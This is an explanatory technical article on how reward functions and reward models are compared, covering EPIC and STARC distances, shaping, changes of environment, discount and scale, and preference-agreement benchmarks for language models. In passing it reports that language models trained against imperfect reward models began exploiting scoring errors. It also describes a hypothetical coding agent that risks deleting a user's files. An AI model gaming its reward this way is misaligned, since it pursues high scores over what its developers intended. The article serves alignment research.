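Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that leads to the left room or the right room with equal probability. Nothing further happens in either room. $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 for each room, while $R_2$ gives 11 for the left room and −9 for the right. The gamble has an expected reward of 1 under both, so an agent maximising either one takes it. A developer then deploys both agents where the gamble leads to the left room only 10% of the time. Its expected reward is still 1 under $R_1$, but under $R_2$ it falls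 to $0.1 \times 11 - 0.9 \times 9 = -7$, so staying is better.

| | Left room at 50% | Left room at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gamble under $R_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the gamble under $R_2$ | 1 | −7 |
| Choice of the $R_1$ agent | gamble | gamble |
| Choice of the $R_2$ agent | gamble | stay |
| STARC distance (1 means opposite rankings) | 0 | 1 |
| EPIC distance (discount 0.9, uniform weights) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

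Depending on $R_2$, the gamble can have any value at the new odds, not just −7. If $R_2$ assigns $1+k$ to the left room and $1-k$ to the right, the gamble is worth 1 at even odds whatever $k$ is, but $1 - 0.8k$ at the new odds.

Skalse and colleagues proved the general version in 2022, as Theorem 4.2 of their work on invariance. For any reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, we can choose any target expected reward for each state and action whose probabilities differ between the sets. Some successor redistribution of the reward function under the first set has exactly those expected rewards under the second. This is possible because each such state and action imposes only two equations, one for the expected reward under each set. There are at least two next states, so there are at least two rewards to adjust. The equations cannot conflict, because two different lists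 of probabilities that both sum to 1 are never multiples of each other.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers rewards from behaviour that successor redistribution doesn't change. So even unlimited demonstrations from a simulator can't guarantee that the learned reward function will suit a robot in a world with slightly different physics.

A slight difference in physics can do more than slight harm. Skalse and Abate presumed otherwise in their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but they later proved that every class of reward functions that such data cannot distinguish in the old environment contains functions at the maximum STARC distance in the new one. This holds however small the change is, even if it affects only one state. In the gamble, if $R_2$ pays −399 for the left room and 401 for the right, moving the left room's chance from 50% to 51%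 makes the gamble worth −7 again.

Rewards like these are extreme for a decision in which only 1 was at stake. The value of the gamble changes by the shift in probability times the difference between the two rooms' rewards. With the original 11 and −9, the $R_2$ agent keeps gambling until the left room's chance falls below 45%. A small shift in the environment is therefore dangerous mainly when the differences in reward between an action's possible outcomes are large compared with the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Anyone with the reward functions can check for this directly.

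Theorem 4.2 also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Shaping can still change behaviour, because it then adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. The expectation uses the old transition probabilities, so the added terms no longer cancel when those probabilities change.

When a language model answers a single question, the next state is the text so far plus the word it picks, so there are no random outcomes to redistribute reward between. Tool results and users' replies are less predictable, and their probabilities can easily differ between testing and deployment.

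### A new discount rate

Shaping cancels over a run only if the agent uses the discount rate that the shaping was built for. If the shaping uses $\gamma_1$ and the agent uses $\gamma_2$, the added reward splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term is ordinary shaping at the new rate, so it cancels. The last term remains as a reward for entering states with high or low potential.

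Shaping a reward at one discount and using it at another can reverse an agent's preferences. Take the two states x and y again, where the agent chooses its next state and $R$ gives 1 for choosing y. If y has a potential of 20 and the shaping uses a discount of 0.9, the shaped reward is 19 for moving from x to y, −1 for staying in y, −20 for moving back and 0 for staying in x. At that discount, an agent that starts in x, moves to y and stays there gets a total discounted reward of 10 under both reward functions. At a discount of 0.99, the same behaviour gets 100 under $R$ but $19 - 99 = -80$ under the shaped reward, so an agent trained on the shaped reward would stay in x. Each choice of y is worth $1 - 0.09 \times 20 = -0.8$ at this discount instead of 1, so the two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders.

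EPIC misses this too. Its canonicalisation uses the discount rate, though not the transition probabilities, so at 0.9 it gives this pair a distance of 0. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the discount rate, the worst case is again the maximum STARC distance, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. This is a problem because designers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate produced a given policy. Prior knowledge sometimes helps. For example, if the true reward function is known to reward only a single transition, the discount rate doesn't affect which policies are optimal.

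### Scale under regularised training

Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to an agent that simply maximises reward. But developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. For a policy $\pi$ over answers $y$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

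The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting it into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), use the same kind of formula for agents that act over many steps and receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, known as entropy regularisation.

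When there are two possible answers, A and B, training multiplies the reference model's odds of answer A by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is A's reward minus B's. The table shows the effect of multiplying a gap of 1 by ten when $\beta$ is 1.

| A's probability in the reference model | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |

The second row matters more for safety. Suppose A is a harmful answer that the reward model mistakenly prefers. Training leaves A rare at one reward scale and makes it the model's normal answer at the other. EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC all assign the two reward functions a distance of zero.

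Rescaling the reward generally changes policies of this exponential form. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that shaping and successor redistribution are the only changes to the reward that leave entropy-regularised policies unchanged. A distance that cancels scale is therefore unsafe for predicting the outcome of regularised training with a fixed $\beta$. If developers retune $\beta$ for each reward function, scale may not matter, because the policy depends only on the ratio $R/\beta$, so multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten gives the original policy.

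Scale is hard to infer from behaviour because the same ratio of reward gap to $\beta$ produces the same choices. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the reward gap could be 1 with a $\beta$ of 1, or 10 with a $\beta$ of 10. Skalse and Abate find that assuming the wrong $\beta$ still gives a reward function that ranks policies correctly, but with the wrong scale.

Scale also matters when a developer adds two reward functions together. Suppose a helpfulness score gives answers A and B 1 and 0, and a harmlessness score gives them 0 and 0.6. A's total is higher by 0.4. Multiplying the harmlessness score by ten doesn't change which answer scores higher on harmlessness, but B's total is now higher by 5. With a 50/50 reference model and a $\beta$ of 1, the probability of A falls from 60% to 0.7%. A team that replaced one harmlessness model with another at distance zero could reverse the trained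 system's behaviour. A simple precaution is to report the ratio of the compared reward functions' sizes after canonicalisation alongside the distance.

### What shaping changes besides the ranking of policies

Even when the environment and the discount rate stay fixed, shaping can affect how quickly an agent learns. In a long corridor with a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and a discount of 0.9, an agent that starts by acting at random gets no feedback until it happens to reach the goal. Suppose shaping is added in which each cell's potential is the return that the best policy would earn from there. Every step towards the goal then has a reward of exactly 0, and every step away has a negative reward, about −0.07 when the goal is ten steps off. The agent can find the best action from immediate rewards alone.

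Reversing the sign of these potentials has the opposite effect. At ten steps from the goal, a step away from it now earns about 0.07 and a step towards it earns nothing, so a learner that has not yet discovered the goal tends to drift away. The optimal policy is the same in all three versions, and EPIC and STARC both give a distance of zero between them. But if training stops early, the resulting agents may behave quite differently.

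Whether a distance should ignore shaping depends on what it is used for. Gleave and colleagues wanted to assess a reward function separately from the training algorithm, because an agent can fail on a good reward if the algorithm optimises it badly. Ignoring shaping is right for that purpose, but wrong for predicting what a particular training run will produce.

Shaping can also change which of two runs has the higher return. Over $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, it adds $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return. In an endless run, only the $-\Phi(s_0)$ term remains, so the comparison can change if the two runs begin in different states. The original and shaped reward functions still rank all policies the same way for any distribution of starting states.

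Short clips, a common source of human feedback, are even more sensitive because their final states also count. For example, one clip might show an agent moving from x to y in one step, and another might show it staying in y for one step. $R$ gives both a reward of 1, while the shaped version with a potential of 20 gives the first 19 and the second −1. In the usual model of human labellers, the odds of choosing a clip grow exponentially with its lead in return. The model therefore predicts an even split under $R$, but under the shaped version it predicts that labellers will almost always choose the first clip. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under this model, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine every reward except those for impossible transitions.

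A learned reward function could therefore do badly on held-out clip comparisons and still train exactly the right policy. But if a team used the reward function to decide which of two situations to put an agent in, the difference in potential would be an error.

### Should the measure depend on the environment?

EPIC and STARC differ in how much they assume about the environment. In the gamble, STARC's distance of 0 is correct at even odds but does not indicate what will happen at 10%. EPIC's distance of 0.68 overstates the difference at even odds but is a useful warning about the change.

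Gleave and colleagues had this second situation in mind. They assume that a developer knows the states, actions and discount rate, but can learn the transition probabilities only by interacting with an environment. Perhaps nobody has interacted with the deployment environment yet. EPIC therefore includes transitions that are impossible in training but might become possible later, and its regret bound applies to environments the developer has never seen.

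A theorem of Skalse and Abate gives this position some support. Two reward functions rank all probability distributions over runs from the same starting state in the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and scale, the two transformations that EPIC cancels. Requiring agreement on all these distributions is slightly too strict for comparing policies, because some of the distributions cannot arise from any policy in any environment. This is why the earlier pair of reward functions, with the rewards 1 and 0.1 swapped, could rank policies alike in every environment despite an EPIC distance of 0.70.

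In the paper that introduced STARC, Skalse and colleagues reply that its dependence on the environment is not a meaningful limitation. Their VAL canonicalisation needs only samples of transitions, not a formula for their probabilities, and any reinforcement learning setup can provide such samples. If the reward function is meant for a different environment, the samples can come from that environment instead.

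EPIC can assign a small distance to reward functions with opposite preferences if they share a large reward, as in the earlier example with the reward of 100. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in any environment, this weakness affects every distance with a linear canonicalisation that cancels shaping but not successor redistribution. These distances still have a weaker guarantee like EPIC's regret bound, which holds for all transition probabilities at once. Skalse and colleagues consider it much less informative, because a loss that is small compared with the largest rewards may still be most of what an agent could have earned.

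The mathematical objection seems right, but the practical reply works only if somebody can sample from the deployment environment. A warehouse operator with a fixed layout can, so STARC is the better choice there. A company releasing a general-purpose agent usually can't, and a STARC distance of 0 in the training environment guarantees nothing once the transition probabilities change. EPIC might detect a reward difference that matters under the new probabilities, although large shared rewards for events that never happen can hide it.

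Developers who can list the environments that worry them could compute a STARC distance in each one and report the largest. A small maximum would limit the relative loss in every environment on the list. However, they would have to estimate new value functions for each environment.

### What several environments reveal

Agreement in several environments is also stronger evidence that two reward functions are alike than agreement in one. In the gamble, an expected reward of 1 at even odds means only that the rewards for the two rooms add up to 2. If the expected reward is also 1 when the left room's chance is 10%, both rewards must be 1. If it is −7, they must be 11 and −9. Determining the rewards for an action with $n$ possible next states takes $n$ environments whose probability vectors are linearly independent.

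This calculation assumes that somebody can observe expected rewards. Cao and colleagues worked out what an observer can learn from behaviour alone. They mention the economist Robert Lucas's warning that patterns in people's behaviour can change when policy changes, because people adjust their decisions to the new rules. Predicting their new decisions requires knowing what they are trying to achieve.

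They assume an entropy-regularised agent whose reward $f(s,a)$ depends on the state and the action but not on the next state. Suppose an observer knows the agent's policy $\pi$, its discount rate, the transition probabilities and the strength $\lambda$ of the regularisation. Then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

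leads to exactly the observed policy, and $v$ is the agent's value function. The policy therefore leaves one unknown number per state. With 32 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 128 entries, and perfect knowledge of the policy fixes only 96 dimensions. The observer can't tell whether the agent took an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

Watching a second agent with the same reward function but a different discount rate, or different transition probabilities, can separate the two motives. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function is then known up to an added constant, as long as the two settings are different enough. Their exact condition is that the equation

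$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. The symbols with tildes belong to the second setting.

The example with x and y meets this condition for any two different discount rates. With $\lambda = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, an agent chooses y 73% of the time under both $R$ and the version shaped with a potential of 20. With a discount of 0.99, it still chooses y 73% of the time under $R$, but only 31% under the shaped version.

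Changing the discount rate can't reveal every difference, however. If rewards depend on the next state, as in the gamble, successor redistribution leaves expected rewards the same at every discount rate. An observer couldn't tell the $R_1$ and $R_2$ agents apart at any discount rate while the odds stayed even. Only a change in the transition probabilities could reveal the difference. The theorem for two environments doesn't directly cover this case, because with such rewards, changing the transition probabilities also changes $f$.

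An observer can sometimes identify an agent's reward function, up to a constant, from its behaviour in a single environment. Cao and colleagues show that this is possible when episodes have a fixed length, the reward function doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits to states. Future rewards matter less near the end of an episode, so observing how the agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches gives much the same information as observing it at different discount rates.

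With real data, the settings need to be well separated, because the observer can only estimate the policies. In the example with x and y, recovering the potential means dividing by the difference between the two discount rates, which multiplies errors in the estimates by roughly 100 if the rates are 0.90 and 0.91, but only by about 2.5 if they are 0.90 and 0.50.

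## What agreement between preference models leaves out

EPIC and STARC compare rules that give a reward for every step. The reward model used to train a language model scores a whole answer at once, and researchers usually compare these reward models by checking whether they rank the same answers higher. This is easy to measure, but it leaves out how much better one answer is than another, which matters for only some uses.

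### Three ways to measure agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the same order as a reference, such as a set of human labels. If the reference is a second model, this share is the pairwise agreement between the two. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement. If two reward models each match the labels on 75% of pairs, they agree with each other on every pair when they make the same mistakes, but on only half the pairs when they have no mistakes in common.

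Benchmarks often use a stricter test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name for reward models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases contain one good answer and three bad ones. A model passes such a case if it scores the good answer highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of them. The order of the bad answers doesn't count, so a reward model that prefers a dangerous answer to a merely unhelpful one gets the same credit as a model with the opposite preference.

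Rank correlation compares two complete rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so without ties it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of scores, so swapping first and last place lowers it more than swapping neighbours.

A third approach starts from each system's choices, fits a utility to each outcome and takes the Pearson correlation between the two systems' utilities.

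| Score | What it ignores |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with one good answer and several bad ones | order of the bad answers, size of all gaps |
| Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau | size of all gaps |
| Spearman's correlation | size of all gaps, except through the ranks |
| Pearson correlation of fitted utilities | a constant added to all utilities, a positive factor multiplying them |

### The constant that comparisons cannot determine

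To turn choices into scores, researchers need an assumption about how the choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

The labeller picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when its score is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time when it is 3 points higher. Training a reward model adjusts its scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

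Only the difference between the two scores affects this probability. Adding a number $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have a different constant, and no number of such comparisons will determine any of them. Adding these constants is the simplest case of potential shaping, with a potential for the prompt and none for the answers.

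Here are two reward models that make identical predictions about every choice:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better answer | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 1, worse answer | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, better answer | 1 | −4 |
| Prompt 2, worse answer | 0 | −5 |

The Euclidean distance between the two columns is 10, and their correlation is only 0.10. Both numbers would mislead anyone checking whether the models prefer the same answers, which they do. Subtracting each prompt's average score from its answers' scores fixes this, because both columns become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5.

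The constant also doesn't affect training a language model on these scores, with or without a KL penalty, because it raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. It does matter if a developer uses the scores across prompts, for example in a filter that blocks any answer scoring below −1. With model 1, this filter blocks nothing, but with model 2 it blocks both answers to prompt 2, including the good one. A comparison that subtracts the averages would hide this difference.

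The data do determine the scale of the scores, because larger gaps predict more lopsided choices, but a Pearson correlation discards it.

### Same ranking, different gambles

In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, systems 1 and 4 ranked everything alike but chose differently when offered a gamble. Systems with the same ranking can differ much more than those two did. Suppose one system gives three outcomes the utilities 1, 0.9 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.1 and 0. They agree on every pair, but the first would rather have the middle outcome for certain than a coin flip between the best and the worst, and the second would rather have the coin flip.

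Suppose these systems are coding agents. The best outcome is finishing a job without help, the middle one is stopping to ask the user, and the worst is deleting the user's files. The first agent goes ahead without asking only if its chance of success is above 90%, while the second needs only a chance above 10%. The second agent's decisions can have a regret of almost 0.8, measured by the first agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A test of which outcomes the agents prefer would show no difference between them. The Pearson correlation of their utilities does detect the difference, since it is 0.65.

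Real models differ in this way. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in per cent. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model consistently preferred portfolios with higher return and lower risk. They then estimated how each model trades return against risk, using the utility $\mu - \beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, where a larger $\beta$ means greater risk aversion. Their estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

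Suppose one portfolio has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's $\beta$, their utilities are 4.6 and 6.9, so the riskier portfolio is better. With Ministral's, they are 3.6 and −1.4, so the safer one is much better. The two models would still agree completely on a test that contained only pairs with an obviously better portfolio.

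### Why noisy choices reveal more

Inconsistent choices can carry more information than consistent ones because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of inconsistency depends on the size of the gap between the two options' scores.

| Choice | Utilities 1, 0.9, 0 | Utilities 1, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 52% | 71% |
| Middle over worst | 71% | 52% |
| Best over worst | 73% | 73% |

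Asking the first question a hundred times would usually be enough to tell the systems apart. If all the utilities were multiplied by 100, which has the same effect as dividing the noise by 100, every percentage in the table would rise above 99.99%, and in practice only the order could be observed.

Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for reward functions. Unlimited noisy comparisons of complete runs determine the reward function, including its scale, except for the rewards of transitions that can never occur and shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale, and they may leave more undetermined. When the noiseless comparisons are of clips, only the scale is lost in some environments, but in others the observer cannot rule out any change that preserves the order of the individual rewards and keeps zero rewards at zero.

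The environment matters because a clip's return is a sum of rewards. If someone prefers one step with reward $a$ to two steps with reward $b$, we learn something about the sizes of $a$ and $b$ as well as their order. When a whole answer gets a single score, there is no such sum, so noiseless choices between answers reveal only a ranking. If the options include gambles, the choices also reveal the relative strength of the preferences.

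Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result for noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a labeller presses the wrong button 10% of the time, no matter how strongly they prefer one option, every pair splits 90 to 10 and the choices carry no information about strength of preference. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would still produce gaps between the options' scores, but the size of those gaps would be meaningless.

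Testers can control part of the noise in a language model's choices. The model turns its internal scores for the possible next words into probabilities, and a setting called temperature determines how random the choice between them is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring word, so its choices show only how it ranks the options, not how strongly it prefers one to another. Testers who use temperature zero to get reproducible answers therefore lose information about preference strength. With open-weight models, they can avoid this by reading the scores directly, as Buchanan and Foster did.

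Strength of preference may be less stable than order, however. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse, the odds between the original two shifted. On an index where 1 means no shift, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The order of the portfolios changed much less. A measure based on strength can therefore wrongly indicate that two systems' values differ because their tests offered different options. This is a good reason to repeat a comparison with several sets of options, but not to switch to rankings when the use involves risk.

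### Reward models that rank alike but train differently

Gap sizes matter for training even without any gambles. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. They found that the speed of learning depends on reward variance,

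$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

which measures how far apart the reward model's scores are for the answers that the language model $\pi$ actually tends to write.

Suppose a language model writes answers A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, and another scores them 1, 0.98 and −1. The order and range are the same, so every ranking measure gives perfect agreement. Training strengthens an answer in proportion to its probability times its lead over the average score. For A, this is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ under the first reward model and $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ under the second, so the initial push towards A is fifty times weaker under the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by fifty would make the pushes equal, but it would also make the gap between A and C fifty times larger.

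Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. They also construct cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long, while a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong leads to quick improvement. The inaccurate model does so by giving one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

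The experiments used less extreme reward models. Razin and colleagues took an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others to imitate it. The five differed in how much of their training data came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model being trained, with the rest coming from UltraFeedback, a standard dataset. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but gave the answers closer scores. They put all scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

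| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The sixth reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitations even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the six reward models, improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance on UltraFeedback answers, −0.51 with accuracy on those answers, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation isn't a general rule, because there were only six models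 and the team built one of them specifically to separate accuracy from variance. But the experiment does show that a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee fast training.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model began to exploit errors in the scores. A safety team may care more about this later stage than about speed. It would then learn most from comparing how two reward models rank the answers that a heavily trained model would write.

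The right measure also depends on the language model. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been correct for all of them.

Ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Two reward models that rank the answers the same way will pick the same one, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here. So a difference in the gaps between scores doesn't matter for best-of-N, even though it can greatly slow RLHF.

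### What benchmark scores predict in 2026

Most benchmarks still report accuracy, and the evidence on how well it predicts the results of training is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder, and models score about 20 points lower on it. They also report that its scores correlate highly with performance in later use.

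Later studies are less encouraging about accuracy in general. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, which they chose to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They compared several versions of accuracy with the improvement in an assumed true reward. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The trends were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

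Their explanation is that accuracy counts all ranking errors equally, although some do no harm and a few help. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy started out much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one, and it drifted towards the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers lowered the mediocre answer's score to −1, which accuracy would count as an error, the policy moved directly to the best answer. But a bad answer that scores too high can delay training, even though the best answer still ranks first.

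Shang and colleagues therefore tried an accuracy score that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the language model's current average, because training seldom reinforces such answers. This score usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations were still weak.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, their accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with results after RLHF. A score that also took the quality of the rationale into account had a correlation of 0.95. Similar benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence of similar preferences, as the range from 50% to 100% agreement between two equally accurate models also shows.

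Benchmark scores appear to predict best-of-N results somewhat better than RLHF results, as expected if ranking is what matters in best-of-N. *PRMB* (2026) used reward models to select replies in counselling conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.63 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the similarity of the chosen replies to those of real counsellors. The correlation was 0.70 for PRMB's own specialised benchmark. These figures come from a different task than the RLHF results, so they support the theory only loosely. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that a benchmark with criteria tailored to individual users predicts both best-of-N and RLHF results better than general benchmarks do. As of 2026, a general benchmark score is a reasonable first filter for reward models, but a developer planning to use a reward model for RLHF should test it with the particular language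 model being trained.

### Do language models share preferences?

Researchers use the same tools to study the preferences of language models themselves. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome with a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes normally distributed noise. The choices were coherent enough for the Thurstonian model to fit them well, and larger language models had more similar utilities.

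A correlation between fitted utilities is stronger evidence of similarity than agreement on rankings, because it would distinguish utilities of 1, 0.9, 0 from utilities of 1, 0.1, 0, which give the same ranking. It still ignores how reliably each model chooses the option with higher utility. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, the factor that converts utility into choice probabilities was about forty times as large for Gemma 4 31B as for Llama 3.1 8B. Two such models could have perfectly correlated utilities while one chose almost deterministically and the other almost at random.

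Two models can also agree on choices because both respond to the same superficial features. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed models choices by a fictional user in which a value was always paired with a style. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that is fair and uses informal language. They then swapped the styles and asked the models which assistant the user would choose. A model that had learned the value would predict that the user chooses the harmless, informal one.

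The nine models in the study, which included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, followed the value 30% of the time on average, and each did so less than half the time. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 74% of the test questions (76.8% for models from the same developer and 72.2% for models from different developers). Much of this agreement reflects a shared preference for style over value. Two models that each chose style 70% of the time, independently at random, would agree on 58% of questions.

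The design shows how much agreement can depend on the questions. A model that follows values and one that follows style would agree on all of the original choices and none of the swapped ones. In the benchmark, models predict what somebody else would choose, so it is a limited measure of their own values. Value and style also rarely go together perfectly in real life, and Ashkinaze and colleagues describe their test as a worst case.

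*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models judge each other against a written list of values, called a constitution. Two models respond to the same situation without seeing the constitution, and a third decides which response fits it better. The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, with a disposition vector $v_j$ for each model $j$ and a vector $u_i$ for each judge $i$. The vector $u_i$, called the judge's lens, represents how much weight the judge gives to different aspects of the constitution. Judge $i$ rates model $j$ at $u_i^\top v_j$. From these ratings, the researchers calculate how much each judge trusts each model, then average this trust into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that have higher scores themselves.

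Chang and colleagues suggest comparing models by plotting or clustering their disposition vectors, but the distances between these vectors are partly arbitrary, because the ratings depend only on the products $u_i^\top v_j$. Doubling the first coordinate of every disposition and halving the first coordinate of every lens changes the distances but none of the ratings. Whether two models look close can therefore depend on which of these equivalent solutions the fitting procedure finds. Adding the same vector to every disposition also has no effect, because it adds a constant to all of a judge's ratings, and that constant cancels like the one for each prompt. Comparing the ratings each model receives from each judge, after subtracting the judge's average, avoids both problems.

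The final score averages over situations, values and judges, so two models may have equal scores for different reasons. In one experiment, five language models each took on five personas, and the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. Readers therefore learn little from a similarity score for two models unless they know what instructions each model was given.

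### When one model has several rankings

Fitting one utility to each outcome assumes that a model has a single ranking and departs from it only by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. If a model has a single ranking with independent noise, and it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, then it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition far more often than chance would allow on nearly every task. The violations persisted when the researchers analyzed each wording and order of the options separately.

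A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such violations. If a model follows the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its choices go round in a circle. Chawla and colleagues fitted up to five rankings per model. In their formula, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ under ranking $k$ is

$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}},$$

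where $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of $i$ in that ranking and $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices the model makes at random. In most cases this predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking.

The clearest consequences for measuring similarity came from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B had similar overall rankings, but some of their component rankings disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had different overall rankings but shared some components. Since a user sees only one answer at a time, two models that agree on average can still give conflicting advice.

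Whether the components are separate sets of values is less certain, because they also appeared in questions of fact. When DeepSeek-R1 14B was asked which of two cities was larger, Denver ranked third of 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in the main one, presumably because of confusion about Denver. The researchers also acknowledge that noise shared between related items could look like multiple rankings, and that nobody has confirmed the components by other means.

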